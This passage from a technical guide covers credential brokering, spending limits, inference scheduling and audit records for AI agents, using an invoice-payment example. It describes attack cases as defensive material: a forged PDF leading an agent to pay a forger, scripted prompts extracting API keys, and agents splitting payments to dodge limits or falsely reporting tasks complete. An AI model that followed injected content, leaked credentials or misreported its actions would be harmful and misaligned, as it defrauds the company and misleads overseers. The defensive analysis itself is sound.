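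For Git, Anthropic instead uses a repository's access token while setting up the sandbox and builds the token into the connection to the remote repository. The agent can then download and upload code without handling the token. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how this keeps the token out of reach of code in the sandbox, which matters because Git can store such a token as plain text in the repository's folder.

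A short-lived delegated token instead gives the agent a real credential with limited rights. Auth0's Token Vault stores a user's tokens for outside services and returns the relevant access token to the agent, which then calls the service itself. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a related exchange in version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store. An agent presents an identity document it already holds, receives a token for the store and uses it to retrieve secrets. The agent doesn't need a separate password for the store, but it still ends up with the secrets.

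| | Placeholder and proxy | Whole tool outside the sandbox | Short-lived delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds | a placeholder | no credential for the service | a real token |
| Works with | programs that send the secret unchanged | any kind of authentication | services that issue such tokens |
| A compromised agent can | send any request the broker permits | call the tool with any arguments it accepts | use or leak the token until it expires |
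| Main effort | TLS interception and network rules | a separate program for every tool | narrow rights and a short lifetime |

Anthropic considers narrow rights insufficient by themselves, because they assume there are things Claude cannot do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Running `pay_supplier` outside the sandbox seems best. The tool can accept an invoice number and look up the amount and account itself. A delegated token could be nearly as safe if the bank accepted it for only one exact payment, like the signed tokens that Kodathala and colleagues' ASU gateway can issue.

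### Per-user credentials and revocation

If every agent uses the same company token, a bank's records cannot show which employee a payment was for. In Anthropic's system, a vault holds one end user's credentials, and the developer names the vault when starting a session. Agents in a session for Alice then act with Alice's access. Credentials are separated by session, so all the agents in a session can use the vault's credentials. Docker makes a service's secret available to all sandboxes unless the user limits it to one.

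Passing a user's token along can also make records misleading. Kraishan describes MCP servers that copy the caller's token into their own requests to another service. The other service then records the server's actions as the user's.

With a broker, a company can replace a token once for all its agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, running sessions use an updated key on their next call. The vault documentation instead describes a periodic check, so an update may not take effect immediately.

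Docker applies a changed secret to existing sandboxes without a restart. But if the secret comes from another password store, the proxy reuses the value for 55 minutes by default before it checks the store again. When someone removes a secret that belongs to one sandbox, Docker uses the general secret for that service if there is one, so the payment agent might keep its access to the bank.

Deleting a token from the broker doesn't disable copies that have already leaked. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed secrets from the code of 107 skill repositories, the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies. After a leak, the company therefore has to cancel the token at the bank.

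### Holding a token and using its authority

A broker that never reveals the bank token to the agent will still send €200 to a forger if the agent asks and no rule forbids it, which makes the broker a confused deputy. OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, doesn't prevent this either, according to *AI Identity*.

SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines, illustrates the difference. Docker can let programs in the sandbox request signatures from the user's private key without letting them copy it. Those programs can still log in wherever the key works, if the sandbox's network rules allow the connection. Jin, Guo and Cheung rejected this arrangement because misuse is hard to limit. CapSeal's broker instead logs in itself, runs only commands that fit an approved template, and checks the remote machine's identity against a stored key.

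For the bank token, the broker can add limits one by one:

| Limit added | What it blocks | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint: the bank's host | sending the token to another server | anything the token allows at the bank |
| Method and path: `POST /payments` | reading transactions or changing account settings | pay any amount to anyone |
| Amount: at most €200 | a payment of €2,000 | pay €200 to a forger, repeatedly |
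| Recipient: ACCT-A | a payment to ACCT-B | pay the supplier several times |
| Number: one payment for invoice 4417 | a second payment | pay an invoice that the company disputes |

Products differ in how many of these limits they offer. Anthropic's vault can restrict a secret to certain hosts, but according to Anthropic's *Credentials* (29 November 2026), the entries cannot contain paths or ports, so the vault alone cannot distinguish a payment from any other request to the bank. ZenML's example also attaches the credential to every request for a permitted host, and ZenML suggests adding limits on paths and methods.

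CapSeal checks the method, host, path, size and structure of each HTTP request before it uses the credential. It describes the permitted structure in the JSON Type Definition language, which can list the accepted accounts but cannot limit an amount to €200. A separate policy rule would have to set that limit.

The broker should send a new request built from the values it checked, for the same reason that a runtime should execute the stored action instead of the agent's original call. The list of accepted accounts also needs protection, because a forged account added to the list will pass every later check.

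Even with all five limits, the broker doesn't verify that the goods arrived or that the invoice is genuine. As a further limit, it could release the token only for the exact payment a person has approved.

### Tests of isolation

Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could find a broker's credentials. They all work for Corvic, which makes the product they tested, Corvic Security Vault. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, with 16 probes in total, and wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

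All 16 gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. Neither the sandbox's 20 environment variables nor the 12 usual locations for credential files held a recognisable secret. Three services that return whatever they receive got no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated. The code also couldn't reach the internal addresses where cloud machines can get their own credentials.

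In one connection, the vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, but the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the request failed. Keeping all credentials in one place therefore doesn't ensure that each one is set up correctly.

The test is too small to estimate a failure rate. It didn't cover redirects, OAuth token refresh or a permitted service controlled by an attacker. A search for known patterns can also miss an unfamiliar type of credential.

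Jin, Guo and Cheung compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent direct access to secrets. They used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal an API key. The other two systems leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. None of the three systems leaked an SSH key.

The researchers also tried to make the agent use credentials outside their permitted scope. Every attempt failed, even on the two systems without a broker, so the test cannot show whether CapSeal's limits help. In a separate speed test on local servers, CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

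Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't reduce what a token permits. These scores are the vendor's judgments, not measurements, but they are consistent with the distinction between holding a token and using its authority.

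### The broker as a target

A broker collects many valuable tokens in one place. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for running applications that users upload. Spaces stores the credentials those applications need, and Hugging Face advised affected users to replace theirs.

Kenney and colleagues give no cause for the incident beyond the unauthorised access itself, and they stress that the incident is not evidence that the intruder took or used every secret. Spaces passes secrets to the applications, so it isn't a broker in the sense used here. But a break-in at a broker's store would also force the company to treat every token in it as exposed.

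Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine from the agent. Two containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could give the agent access to the tokens. Infisical also advises making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network. If the broker were reachable from the public internet, strangers could use it to send authenticated requests without obtaining a token.

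The software that supplies secrets to the broker needs the same protection. Docker's proxy can run a helper program outside the sandbox to fetch a secret. Docker tells users to store the helper, and any code or settings it loads, where the sandbox cannot write. An agent that could edit the helper could run its own code outside the sandbox. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker keeps secrets in an ordinary file, and any process that can read the file can copy them.

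CapSeal does not try to defend against attackers who fully control the machine, since they could read the broker's memory or replace its program. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes holding agents' keys in hardware, as passkeys do. This makes the keys much harder to copy, but an attacker who takes over the software that uses them could still misuse them while the break-in lasts.

A company can reduce the damage from a compromised broker by using a separate broker for payments, with a token for one bank account that holds little money. It can also set a daily payment limit at the bank, which still applies if somebody takes over the broker.

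## Limits on parallel work

At the end of the month, the accounts department might ask the agent to pay 300 invoices, including invoice 4417. The agent might start other agents, called child agents, and divide the invoices among them. Even if each payment is correct, together they can overload the bank's interface or exceed the company's budget.

A runtime can limit five different things. (Tokens, in the last row, are the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.)

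| What the runtime limits | Example | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous model requests | 10 at a time | requests over the whole run |
| Simultaneous tool calls | 3 payments in progress | payments over the whole run |
| Child agents | 5, which cannot start more | the work each child does |
| Total actions per run | 400 tool calls | the size of each action and the number of runs |
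| Total money or compute | €1,000 and 2 million tokens | who gets the money |

Caps on simultaneous work limit only how fast an agent works. An agent capped at three simultaneous payments, each taking two seconds, can still make 5,400 payments an hour.

### Slots, queues and deadlines

The usual way to cap simultaneous work is a semaphore, a counter of free slots. A worker takes a slot before it starts a call, waiting if none is free, and returns it afterwards. The agent framework Pydantic AI offers this for model requests. One example in its documentation allows five requests at a time to one model, and another lets two models share ten slots. The limiter is an object in a Python program, so a second copy of the program has its own slots unless the developer connects the two.

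Child agents can deadlock a system that has a fixed number of slots. If five parents hold all five slots while each waits for a child that needs a slot from the same pool, no agent can continue. Parents should therefore release their slots while they wait, or the children should have a separate pool.

Calls without a slot wait in a queue. If the queue has no limit, it can grow until memory runs out or every answer comes too late. A bounded queue refuses new work when it is full. This creates back-pressure, where an overloaded component forces the components that feed it to slow down. Back-pressure works only if the runtime pauses after a refusal, because resending at once adds to the overload.

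A deadline limits how long a call may wait and run. If a payment passes its deadline while still in the runtime's queue, the runtime can drop it safely, because the bank hasn't received anything. Once the runtime has sent the payment, a missed deadline shows only that the reply is late.

### Cancelling a run

Suppose the runtime has sent a €200 payment to the bank and asked the model for its next step when the user presses "stop". Cancelling the model request is fairly simple. According to a forum answer in *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?*, the open-source serving system vLLM drops a waiting request when the client disconnects and interrupts a running one, though sometimes only after the current step. Khan (2026) notes in *Token Budgets* that a cancelled request may never return its final usage figures, so the runtime may not learn what the request cost.

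Cancelling a model request does not stop a payment the runtime has already sent, because the bank processes the payment separately. Closing the connection to the bank only prevents the runtime from receiving the reply. The runtime should therefore start no new calls, empty its queue and pass the cancellation to child agents. It should treat the payment as unresolved until the bank confirms the outcome, as it would after a crash.

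### Two workers and one balance

Parallel workers can also overspend a shared budget even when every check works correctly. Suppose €1,000 remains, and two workers each want to pay a €600 invoice. Either payment fits within the budget, but together they exceed it by €200.

| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | reads €1,000 | | €1,000 |
| 10:00:01 | | reads €1,000 | €1,000 |
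| 10:00:02 | finds that €600 fits and pays | | €400 |
| 10:00:03 | | finds that €600 fits and pays | −€200 |

Both checks use correct arithmetic, but worker B's reading is out of date. Requiring approval for each exact payment doesn't help, because both approvals can be valid.

An atomic reservation closes the gap. Let L be the limit, S the amount spent and R the amount reserved for payments in progress. The ledger admits a new payment of a only if

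S + R + a ≤ L,

and adds a to R in the same atomic step. Worker A's payment fits, since 0 + 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000, and R becomes 600. Worker B's does not, since 0 + 600 + 600 = 1,200. In a database, one statement can do both the check and the reservation:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 600
WHERE name = 'suppliers'
  AND spent + reserved + 600 <= spend_limit;
```

The database must apply updates to the same row one after another. The statement then changes one row for worker A and none for worker B. A worker may pay only if its statement changed a row. When the bank confirms the payment, the ledger moves €600 from R to S. If the bank definitely refuses it, the ledger subtracts €600 from R and worker B can try again.

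Khan reproduced this race with model costs instead of payments. Three child agents shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each made one model call that cost 23 units. When each child checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards, the group spent 69 units in each of the 30 runs. This could happen even on a single processor, because the program switched to the next child whenever one was waiting for the model. With a lock and a reservation before each call, none of the 30 runs overspent. The runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

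Khan's solution is a budget type in Rust. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a child. A correct lock prevented overspending just as well, but a developer can forget to add one.

### Dividing a budget or sharing it

A runtime can also give each child a separate share of the budget. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agent sessions, subtracts a child's allowance from the parent's when the parent hands over work, so the two cannot spend the same money. This depends on validating the amounts. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a child. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

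Splitting a budget into separate shares can leave money unused. If each of the two workers gets €500, neither can pay a €600 invoice. In Khan's test, three children each got 20 of the 60 units, but none could start because the runtime reserved 31 units per call as a precaution. When Khan raised the total to 100, all three finished.

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft dated 20 August, proposes a shared ledger instead. If a payment counts against several budgets, such as a daily limit and a supplier limit, the decision service checks all of them before it reserves anything. If any check fails, it leaves every budget unchanged. The service may run as several copies, but they must behave like a single ledger. If each copy could reserve from its own record of €1,000, both €600 payments would again pass.

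### Reserving the cost of a model call

The amount of an invoice is known before the payment, but the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes. A runtime can reserve an upper bound:

r = (price per input token × estimated input tokens) + (price per output token × maximum output tokens).

The runtime reserves an estimated cost before each call and returns the unused part afterward. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a test with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap, the runtime completed 22 tasks and refused 18, spending about 4 cents. Khan projected a cost of 7.3 cents without the cap.

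The bound doesn't hold for every model, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output token limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning control as the main limit.

### Reservations after a crash

If a worker crashes after reserving €600, the money could stay reserved forever. A faulty agent could use up a budget without paying anybody by requesting reservations and never reporting back. AADP therefore lets a permission carry a deadline. If the deadline passes without a report, the decision service must record the expiry, cancel the permission and release the reservation.

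This rule is risky for payments. Suppose worker A sends the €600 just before the deadline and crashes before reporting. The bank pays, but the ledger releases the reservation and shows €1,000 available. Worker B can then pay another €600. AADP forbids a worker from repeating a payment whose outcome is unknown, but it doesn't stop worker B from paying a different invoice.

A safer ledger records whether sending may have begun. Before contacting the bank, the worker changes the reservation from "held" to "sending" in an atomic step that fails if the reservation has expired. A held reservation can expire automatically because no payment has gone out, but one marked "sending" counts against the budget until the bank confirms the outcome, however long that takes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that follows a similar principle. The runtime records the intended action and reserves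 limited permissions before it contacts an outside service. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the runtime doesn't treat the missing reply as evidence that nothing happened.

### Why limits must be cumulative

An agent can split a large payment into small ones, as in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, so a limit of €600 per payment needs a limit on the total as well. The total must include all spending, through any payment tool, by child agents and in later runs. AADP lets tools with different names draw on the same budget, so an agent cannot get a new allowance by switching from `pay_supplier` to another payment tool. The runtime should keep the total outside the checkpoint, like its record of approved payments.

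If a daily limit of €1,000 resets at midnight, an agent can spend €2,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling limit prevents this by counting the spending of the previous 24 hours at every payment.

### Defaults in agent frameworks

A limit may apply to one run, one program or a whole deployment, and the setting's name often doesn't make clear which. LangGraph's `recursion_limit` counts the steps of one invocation, so invoking the agent again starts a new count. One step can include several tool calls. *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, a thread on LangChain's forum, quotes code that sets the default to 25 unless an environment variable specifies another number. Defaults change between releases, so developers should check their installed version. In its guide to the error raised at the limit, LangChain advises developers to look for an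 unintended loop first, and to pass a higher limit if the agent needs more steps.

The configured limit may also differ from the one that applies. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that setting the limit to 100 worked on a local computer, but the hosted version still stopped at 25. Runs ended too early in that case, but an applied limit higher than the configured one would be harder to notice.

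By default, GitHub's agentic workflows run only one agent job per engine, such as Copilot, at a time across all workflows, according to GitHub's *Concurrency Control*. A developer can add the workflow's name to the concurrency setting to give each workflow its own slot, so ten workflows could run ten jobs at once. Neither version limits how many jobs run in a day.

Step limits are also poor substitutes for limits on money. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of 2 cents in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, setting limits of 20 steps, five iterations and four turns instead of using the defaults. All three overspent in all 30 runs. So did two tools that tracked costs but checked them only after each call. Khan's budget type refused calls in advance and never overspent. The tiny budget exaggerates the cost trackers' problem, since one extra call matters much less with a budget of $100. But parallel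 workers can each make an extra call before the tracker updates.

### What runaway agents have cost

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from the public issue trackers of agent projects between 2023 and April 2026. In one, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the step that condenses long conversations got stuck in a loop. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Another agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call to a model that monitored its work.

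The catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 related entries such as requests for missing budget features. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110, and races or uncontrolled spending among child agents account for 11. These categories are rough, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately. Khan searched for budget failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur in many projects but not how common they are.

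These failures build up over many calls, but *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that earlier research on exhausting models' resources concentrated on single calls. Developers therefore need to test sequences of calls as well as single prompts that use a lot of resources.

### Admission and scheduling in vLLM

The serving system has its own limits, which protect the hardware that all the agents share. vLLM processes many requests together in short iterations. It first reads each prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the output token by token. Every active request uses space in the KV cache, the GPU memory that holds intermediate results.

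Admission control decides whether the system accepts a request at all, while scheduling decides which accepted requests run next. These are the main settings in vLLM's documentation, as of October 2026:

| Setting | What it limits or decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `max_num_queued_reqs` | requests waiting or running | no limit |
| `max_num_queued_tokens` | total prompt tokens of requests still in prefill | no limit |
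| `max_num_seqs` | sequences, roughly requests, in one iteration | 128 |
| `max_num_batched_tokens` | tokens in one iteration | 2,048 |
| `policy` | order of requests | first come, first served |
| `watermark` | share of the KV cache kept free when admitting requests to the running group | 0 |

The values 128 and 2,048 are fallbacks meant mainly for testing, and operators should set their own. According to the release notes, *v0.29.0*, vLLM added both queue limits in that version. When a request would exceed either limit, vLLM rejects it with HTTP error 503, "service unavailable", and the client can try another server. By default, the queue can grow without limit. Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, also leaves its check for overloaded workers off by default in version 1.2.1.

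The limit on queued tokens can keep waiting times short. If the server reads 10,000 prompt tokens a second and users should wait at most two seconds for the first token, the operator sets the limit to 20,000 tokens. vLLM counts all of a prompt's tokens toward the limit until it has finished reading the prompt, so it sometimes rejects requests earlier than necessary.

When vLLM on AWS's own chips reaches `max_num_seqs`, new prompts wait until running requests finish rather than being rejected, according to AWS. By default, vLLM also checks that the whole prompt fits in the KV cache before admitting it.

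Badly chosen settings can cause the overload they are meant to prevent. In *The vLLM server fails on large max-num-batched-tokens*, a user reports that a server crashed when it needed 5.34 GiB of GPU memory and only 4.67 GiB was free. vLLM doesn't reduce `max-num-batched-tokens` to fit the hardware.

### Sharing a server among tenants

None of the settings in the table gives each tenant, such as a customer or department, its own quota. vLLM can rank requests by priority, but one department's 300 invoice agents could still fill the queue.

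llm-d is open-source software that can manage the queue in front of several vLLM servers. Red Hat (2026) describes the version in Red Hat AI Inference 3.5, from August. It groups requests into priority bands and gives each tenant a separate queue within its band. To measure how busy the servers are, it can compute

s = (1/n) × Σ max(qᵢ, kᵢ),

where n is the number of servers, qᵢ is the pressure on server i's queue and kᵢ the pressure on its KV cache. If two servers score 0.9 and 0.5, s is 0.7. A band with a ceiling of 0.6 then has to wait, as do all the bands below it, while a higher band with a ceiling of 0.9 can continue. Within a band, the tenants take turns. A request waits until there is capacity, its time limit expires or a queue limit causes a rejection.

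In Red Hat's own tests, a tenant that sent a burst of requests waited much longer than two other tenants in the same band. Requests in the three higher service classes mostly got their first token in under a second, while those in the lowest class waited far longer. The tests used one model on one type of GPU, and Red Hat advises operators to repeat them on their own systems.

Taking turns is fair, but it doesn't cap how much each tenant uses. A tenant with long requests uses more GPU time per turn, and on a quiet day one tenant can use nearly all of it. A fixed monthly allowance needs a ledger with atomic reservations, like the one for euros. The gateway itself should also identify the tenant, because an agent that could choose its own tenant name could join several queues.

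llm-d puts higher priority numbers first and vLLM puts lower ones first, so an operator who copies the numbers from one to the other would put the least urgent work first. *Priority in batch api* explains that the operator has to switch on priority scheduling in vLLM.

These settings can limit the number of active requests, the queue length and each tenant's share of turns. They do not affect whether an output is correct. A request that produces a €600 payment to a forger may use fewer tokens than a harmless summary, and an idle server will process it immediately.

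Load can still affect safety indirectly. If a classifier that reviews payments runs on the same server as the 300 invoice agents, their requests can delay its verdicts past the deadline. A runtime that fails closed will then refuse legitimate payments. The operator can prevent this by giving the classifier higher priority or its own server.

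## Telemetry and audit records

After the agent has processed the month's 300 invoices, an engineer might look up invoice 4417 to find out why the payment took 45 seconds, and an auditor might look it up to find out who authorised the payment. Both start from the runtime's telemetry, which is the traces, logs and measurements it records about its own operation.

Engineers use operational traces to find faults. Losing a trace usually does little harm, because a fault that matters will probably occur again. An audit record has to support a claim that someone may later dispute, such as "Alice approved this payment to ACCT-A". The company needs one for every payment, possibly years later, and may have to use it to convince a bank or a court that doesn't trust the company.

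### A minimal record for the payment

| Field | Entry for invoice 4417 | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run | the run's identifier and start time | Which run made the payment? |
| Principal | Alice, and the agent acting for her | On whose behalf? |
| Versions | the model, the runtime and a digest of the policy | Which rules applied? |
| Proposed call | a reference to the stored `pay_supplier` call | What did the model ask for? |
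| Digest | the hash of the call's standard form | Did the approved call and the executed call match? |
| Decision | allowed, with the approver, time and signature | Who authorised it? |
| Execution attempt | attempt 1, its idempotency key and the time | Did the runtime send an instruction, and how often? |
| Service receipt | the bank's reply and payment number | What did the bank accept? |
| Observed outcome | €200 to ACCT-A on the bank statement | Did the money move? |

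As with a budget reservation, the runtime should record the execution attempt before it contacts the bank. After a crash, an attempt without a receipt means the outcome is unknown.

The observed outcome should come from the bank statement rather than the agent's final message, because agents that pay twice often still report the task as completed.

### Following the payment through a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. In its model, a trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation and when it started and ended. All the spans in a trace share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and, except for the first, its parent's identifier.

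OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the tree that results for an agent. An `invoke_agent` span is at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. If the accounts agent asks a child agent to check the supplier, the trace might look like this:

```
invoke_agent accounts-agent        span A1
  chat MODEL-NAME                  span B1   parent A1
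  execute_tool read_invoice        span B2   parent A1
  invoke_agent supplier-checker    span B3   parent A1
    chat MODEL-NAME                span C1   parent B3
  execute_tool pay_supplier        span B4   parent A1
```

If the child agent runs on another machine, the parent has to send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request. A child that ignores them starts a separate trace, and the engineer has to match the two by time or content. A run that resumes after a three-day pause may also begin a new trace. The conventions include a conversation identifier for linking these traces, but an audit record should have a run identifier that the runtime keeps unchanged. None of these identifiers proves who did something, because any program that can send telemetry can attach any identifier to it.

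By default, the trace omits prompts and tool arguments because they may be sensitive. It would show that `pay_supplier` ran and how long it took, but not that it sent €200 to ACCT-A. That is often enough for the engineer, but the auditor also needs the payment details.

An audit record should include both the model the runtime requested and the model that generated the response, which the conventions store in separate fields. The instrumentation only infers the provider, so the provider field may be wrong if a proxy forwards the request to a different provider.

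### Conventions under development

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the agent conventions as "Development", so names and fields can still change. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository still had no official release as of 21 August.

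Software that followed version 1.36.0 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions should keep its old format by default and let users opt in to the newer one. Two tools in the same company can therefore describe the same model call differently. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, reported in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk that some teams believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending older or non-standard fields. Groves also reported that one instrumentation library, OpenInference, claimed compatibility with OpenTelemetry without using the generative AI fields at all. An alert that searches for a new field name will miss this data, so developers should test alerts against the telemetry their own agents produce. A company that has to read its audit records in ten years should define the fields itself and store the format's version with each record.

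### Samples, losses and clocks

Many systems save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. With head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. If it keeps 10% at random and three separate runs each pay a forger, the probability of losing all three traces is 0.9³, or about 73%. The system also can't base its decision on the payment, which hasn't happened yet. For the span that records an agent's creation, OpenTelemetry lists the fields that may matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port.

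With tail sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace after the trace is complete, so it can keep every trace that contains a payment. A rule that keeps only traces with errors would still discard the forger's trace, because the payment succeeds. Audit records should bypass sampling.

Telemetry can also get lost on the way to storage. OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry, queues data when the destination is unavailable. By default, the queue holds 1,000 items and the Collector retries for five minutes before it drops the oldest data, according to OpenTelemetry. Operators can raise both limits and keep the queue on disk so it survives a crash.

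Dash0, which sells monitoring software, recommends configuring the Collector to write data to disk before it confirms receipt. A runtime that makes a payment only after storing an audit record needs this kind of confirmation. If the Collector confirms receipt while the record is only in memory, a crash can destroy the record after the money has been sent.

Clock differences can put events in the wrong order. If the bank's clock runs two seconds behind the runtime's, the bank may appear to accept the payment before the runtime sends it. Here the parent identifiers help, because they don't depend on clocks. They don't help with events on unconnected systems, such as a payment at the bank and a revocation at the approval service. If two clocks differ by at most ε, their timestamps prove that event A came before event B only if

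t(B) − t(A) > ε.

Suppose Alice revokes her approval at 10:00:04 on one clock and the bank pays at 10:00:05 on the other. If the clock uncertainty ε is two seconds, the records are not enough to determine whether the payment was still authorised.

### What hashes, keys and timestamps prove

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the content of entry i and ‖ joins the two. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. This exposes the change only to someone who has an independent copy of a later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log can edit entry 5 and recompute the rest.

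A keyed authentication code, such as HMAC, is a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. A digital signature, like those on ASU's approvals, can be verified without the private key. For an external timestamp, the company sends a hash to an outside service, which records when the hash arrived.

| Method | What it proves | Against whom | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | nobody has changed or reordered the entries up to a known hash | anyone who cannot replace that known hash | rewriting the whole log if nobody outside holds a hash |
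| Keyed authentication code | someone with the secret key produced the entry | outsiders who can write to the log | forgery by anyone who can verify, since they hold the same key |
| Digital signature | someone with the private key signed the entry | everyone without that key | false or backdated entries by the key's owner |
| External timestamp | the entry existed by a certain time | a company that wants to backdate it | an entry that was false from the start |

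An authentication code made with a shared key is therefore useless in a dispute between the company and the bank. A signature from Alice's own device is much better evidence that she approved the payment than one from the company's server. However, none of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited appeared to keep signed approvals.

Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. Someone who steals the signing key on Friday can sign an entry dated Monday but cannot get an outside service to confirm that it existed on Monday. Entries that the service timestamped before the theft remain credible.

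### A valid chain with a payment missing

Suppose the log contains these entries:

```
1  proposed   EUR 200 to ACCT-A, invoice 4417   previous: none
2  approved   the call in entry 1               previous: hash of 1
3  sent       EUR 200 to ACCT-A                 previous: hash of 2
```

Between entries 2 and 3, a script on the same machine pays €900 to ACCT-B with its own bank credentials. The log has no entry for this payment because the script doesn't use the runtime. Every hash still matches, and signatures and timestamps on the three entries would also be valid. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the missing payment either, because the runtime numbers only the events it records.

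The chain also stays valid if somebody deletes entry 3, since no later entry refers to it. Or the company could keep two valid versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Regularly reporting the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party makes both much harder, at least for entries made before the last report.

To find the €900 payment, the auditor needs a source that the runtime doesn't control, such as the bank statement. Each payment on the statement should match exactly one execution attempt, and each attempt should match a payment or a confirmed refusal. The €900 payment would have no matching attempt. For tools that keep no independent record, such as a local program that deletes files, the company has to rely on complete mediation.

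### A proposal for signed receipts

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a common format for recording access decisions. It is an individual Internet-Draft from April 2026, not an adopted standard, and its stated expiry date is 27 October 2026. For the payment, a receipt could contain the following, plus a signature from the gateway that made the decision:

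```
type:           protectmcp:decision
tool_name:      pay_supplier
decision:       allow
policy_digest:  sha256:...
session_id:     ses_...
issued_at:      2026-10-07T10:00:03Z
issuer_id:      sb:issuer:...
```

The gateway converts the receipt to RFC 8785 canonical form and signs it, and anyone with the public key can verify it offline. The verifier must get that key from a trusted source outside the receipt. Otherwise a forger could sign a receipt with their own key and include that key in it. Farley considers this worse than no signature because it creates false confidence. An optional extension links each receipt to the hash of the previous one. Farley also suggests submitting receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project, to get an outside timestamp.

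The receipt proves much less than the minimal record. It contains the gateway's statement that its policy allowed a call to `pay_supplier`, but not the approver, amount or account. An optional field called `action_ref` lets two systems match their receipts for the same action. Farley computes it from the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time, so payments of €200 and €2,000 could have the same `action_ref`. A separate optional digest can cover the arguments, and a company that wants to use receipts as evidence about payments should require it.

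Farley also recommends that verifiers reject receipts older than 24 hours by default to prevent reuse. An auditor reviewing last year's payments would have to disable this check.

The draft lists 11 implementations. Eight come from Farley's organisations. The other three read receipts, evaluate policies or store timestamps, but do not issue receipts.

### Complete records and private data

An auditor would want the full prompt because it may show why the agent chose ACCT-B. But the prompt may also contain employees' names, other suppliers' bank details or a password that someone pasted into the chat. A complete log copies all of this to a place where engineers, and perhaps an outside monitoring company, can read it.

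Removing secrets before the data leaves the runtime is safer than removing them from the log later, though filters miss some. A company can also keep identifiers, decisions and digests in an audit log for years, and hold the full calls in a separate, restricted store that deletes prompts sooner.

Farley's draft forbids prompts and tool arguments in receipts but permits a preview of up to 256 characters alongside the optional digest. The standard form of the payment for invoice 4417 has fewer than 100 characters, so the preview could contain all of it. Implementations should therefore omit the preview.

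A plain digest can also reveal what it covers when there are few possible values. Somebody who knows the account, the invoice number and the currency can hash the payment with every amount up to €10,000. That takes a million attempts, which a laptop can make in seconds. Farley's optional commitment mode prevents this by adding a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ JCS({name, salt, value})).

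The software then hashes the leaves in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and the gateway signs a receipt that contains the root. To prove the amount without revealing the account, the company discloses only the amount field's name, value and salt, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. With four fields, it needs two of these hashes.

If the company has to erase a person's data, it can delete the values and salts. The signature and the chain remain valid because they cover only the root. But the company can no longer prove what the erased fields contained, so it has to decide beforehand which facts it may need in a dispute.

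### From a record of events to an explanation

Suppose the trace shows that the agent read a forged PDF and then paid ACCT-B. This order doesn't establish that the PDF caused the payment, since the agent could have gotten the account from an earlier lookup. Execution provenance is a structured record of how the parts of a run relate, such as which step used which document and which output shaped which argument.

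Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on this subject. They distinguish three ways in which a link between steps can get into the record:

- **Instrumented:** the runtime recorded it directly, for example that the agent opened the PDF.
- **Inferred:** a person or a program worked it out afterwards, for example by running the task again without the PDF to find out whether the account changes.
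- **Declared:** the agent stated it, for example "I used the account on the invoice."

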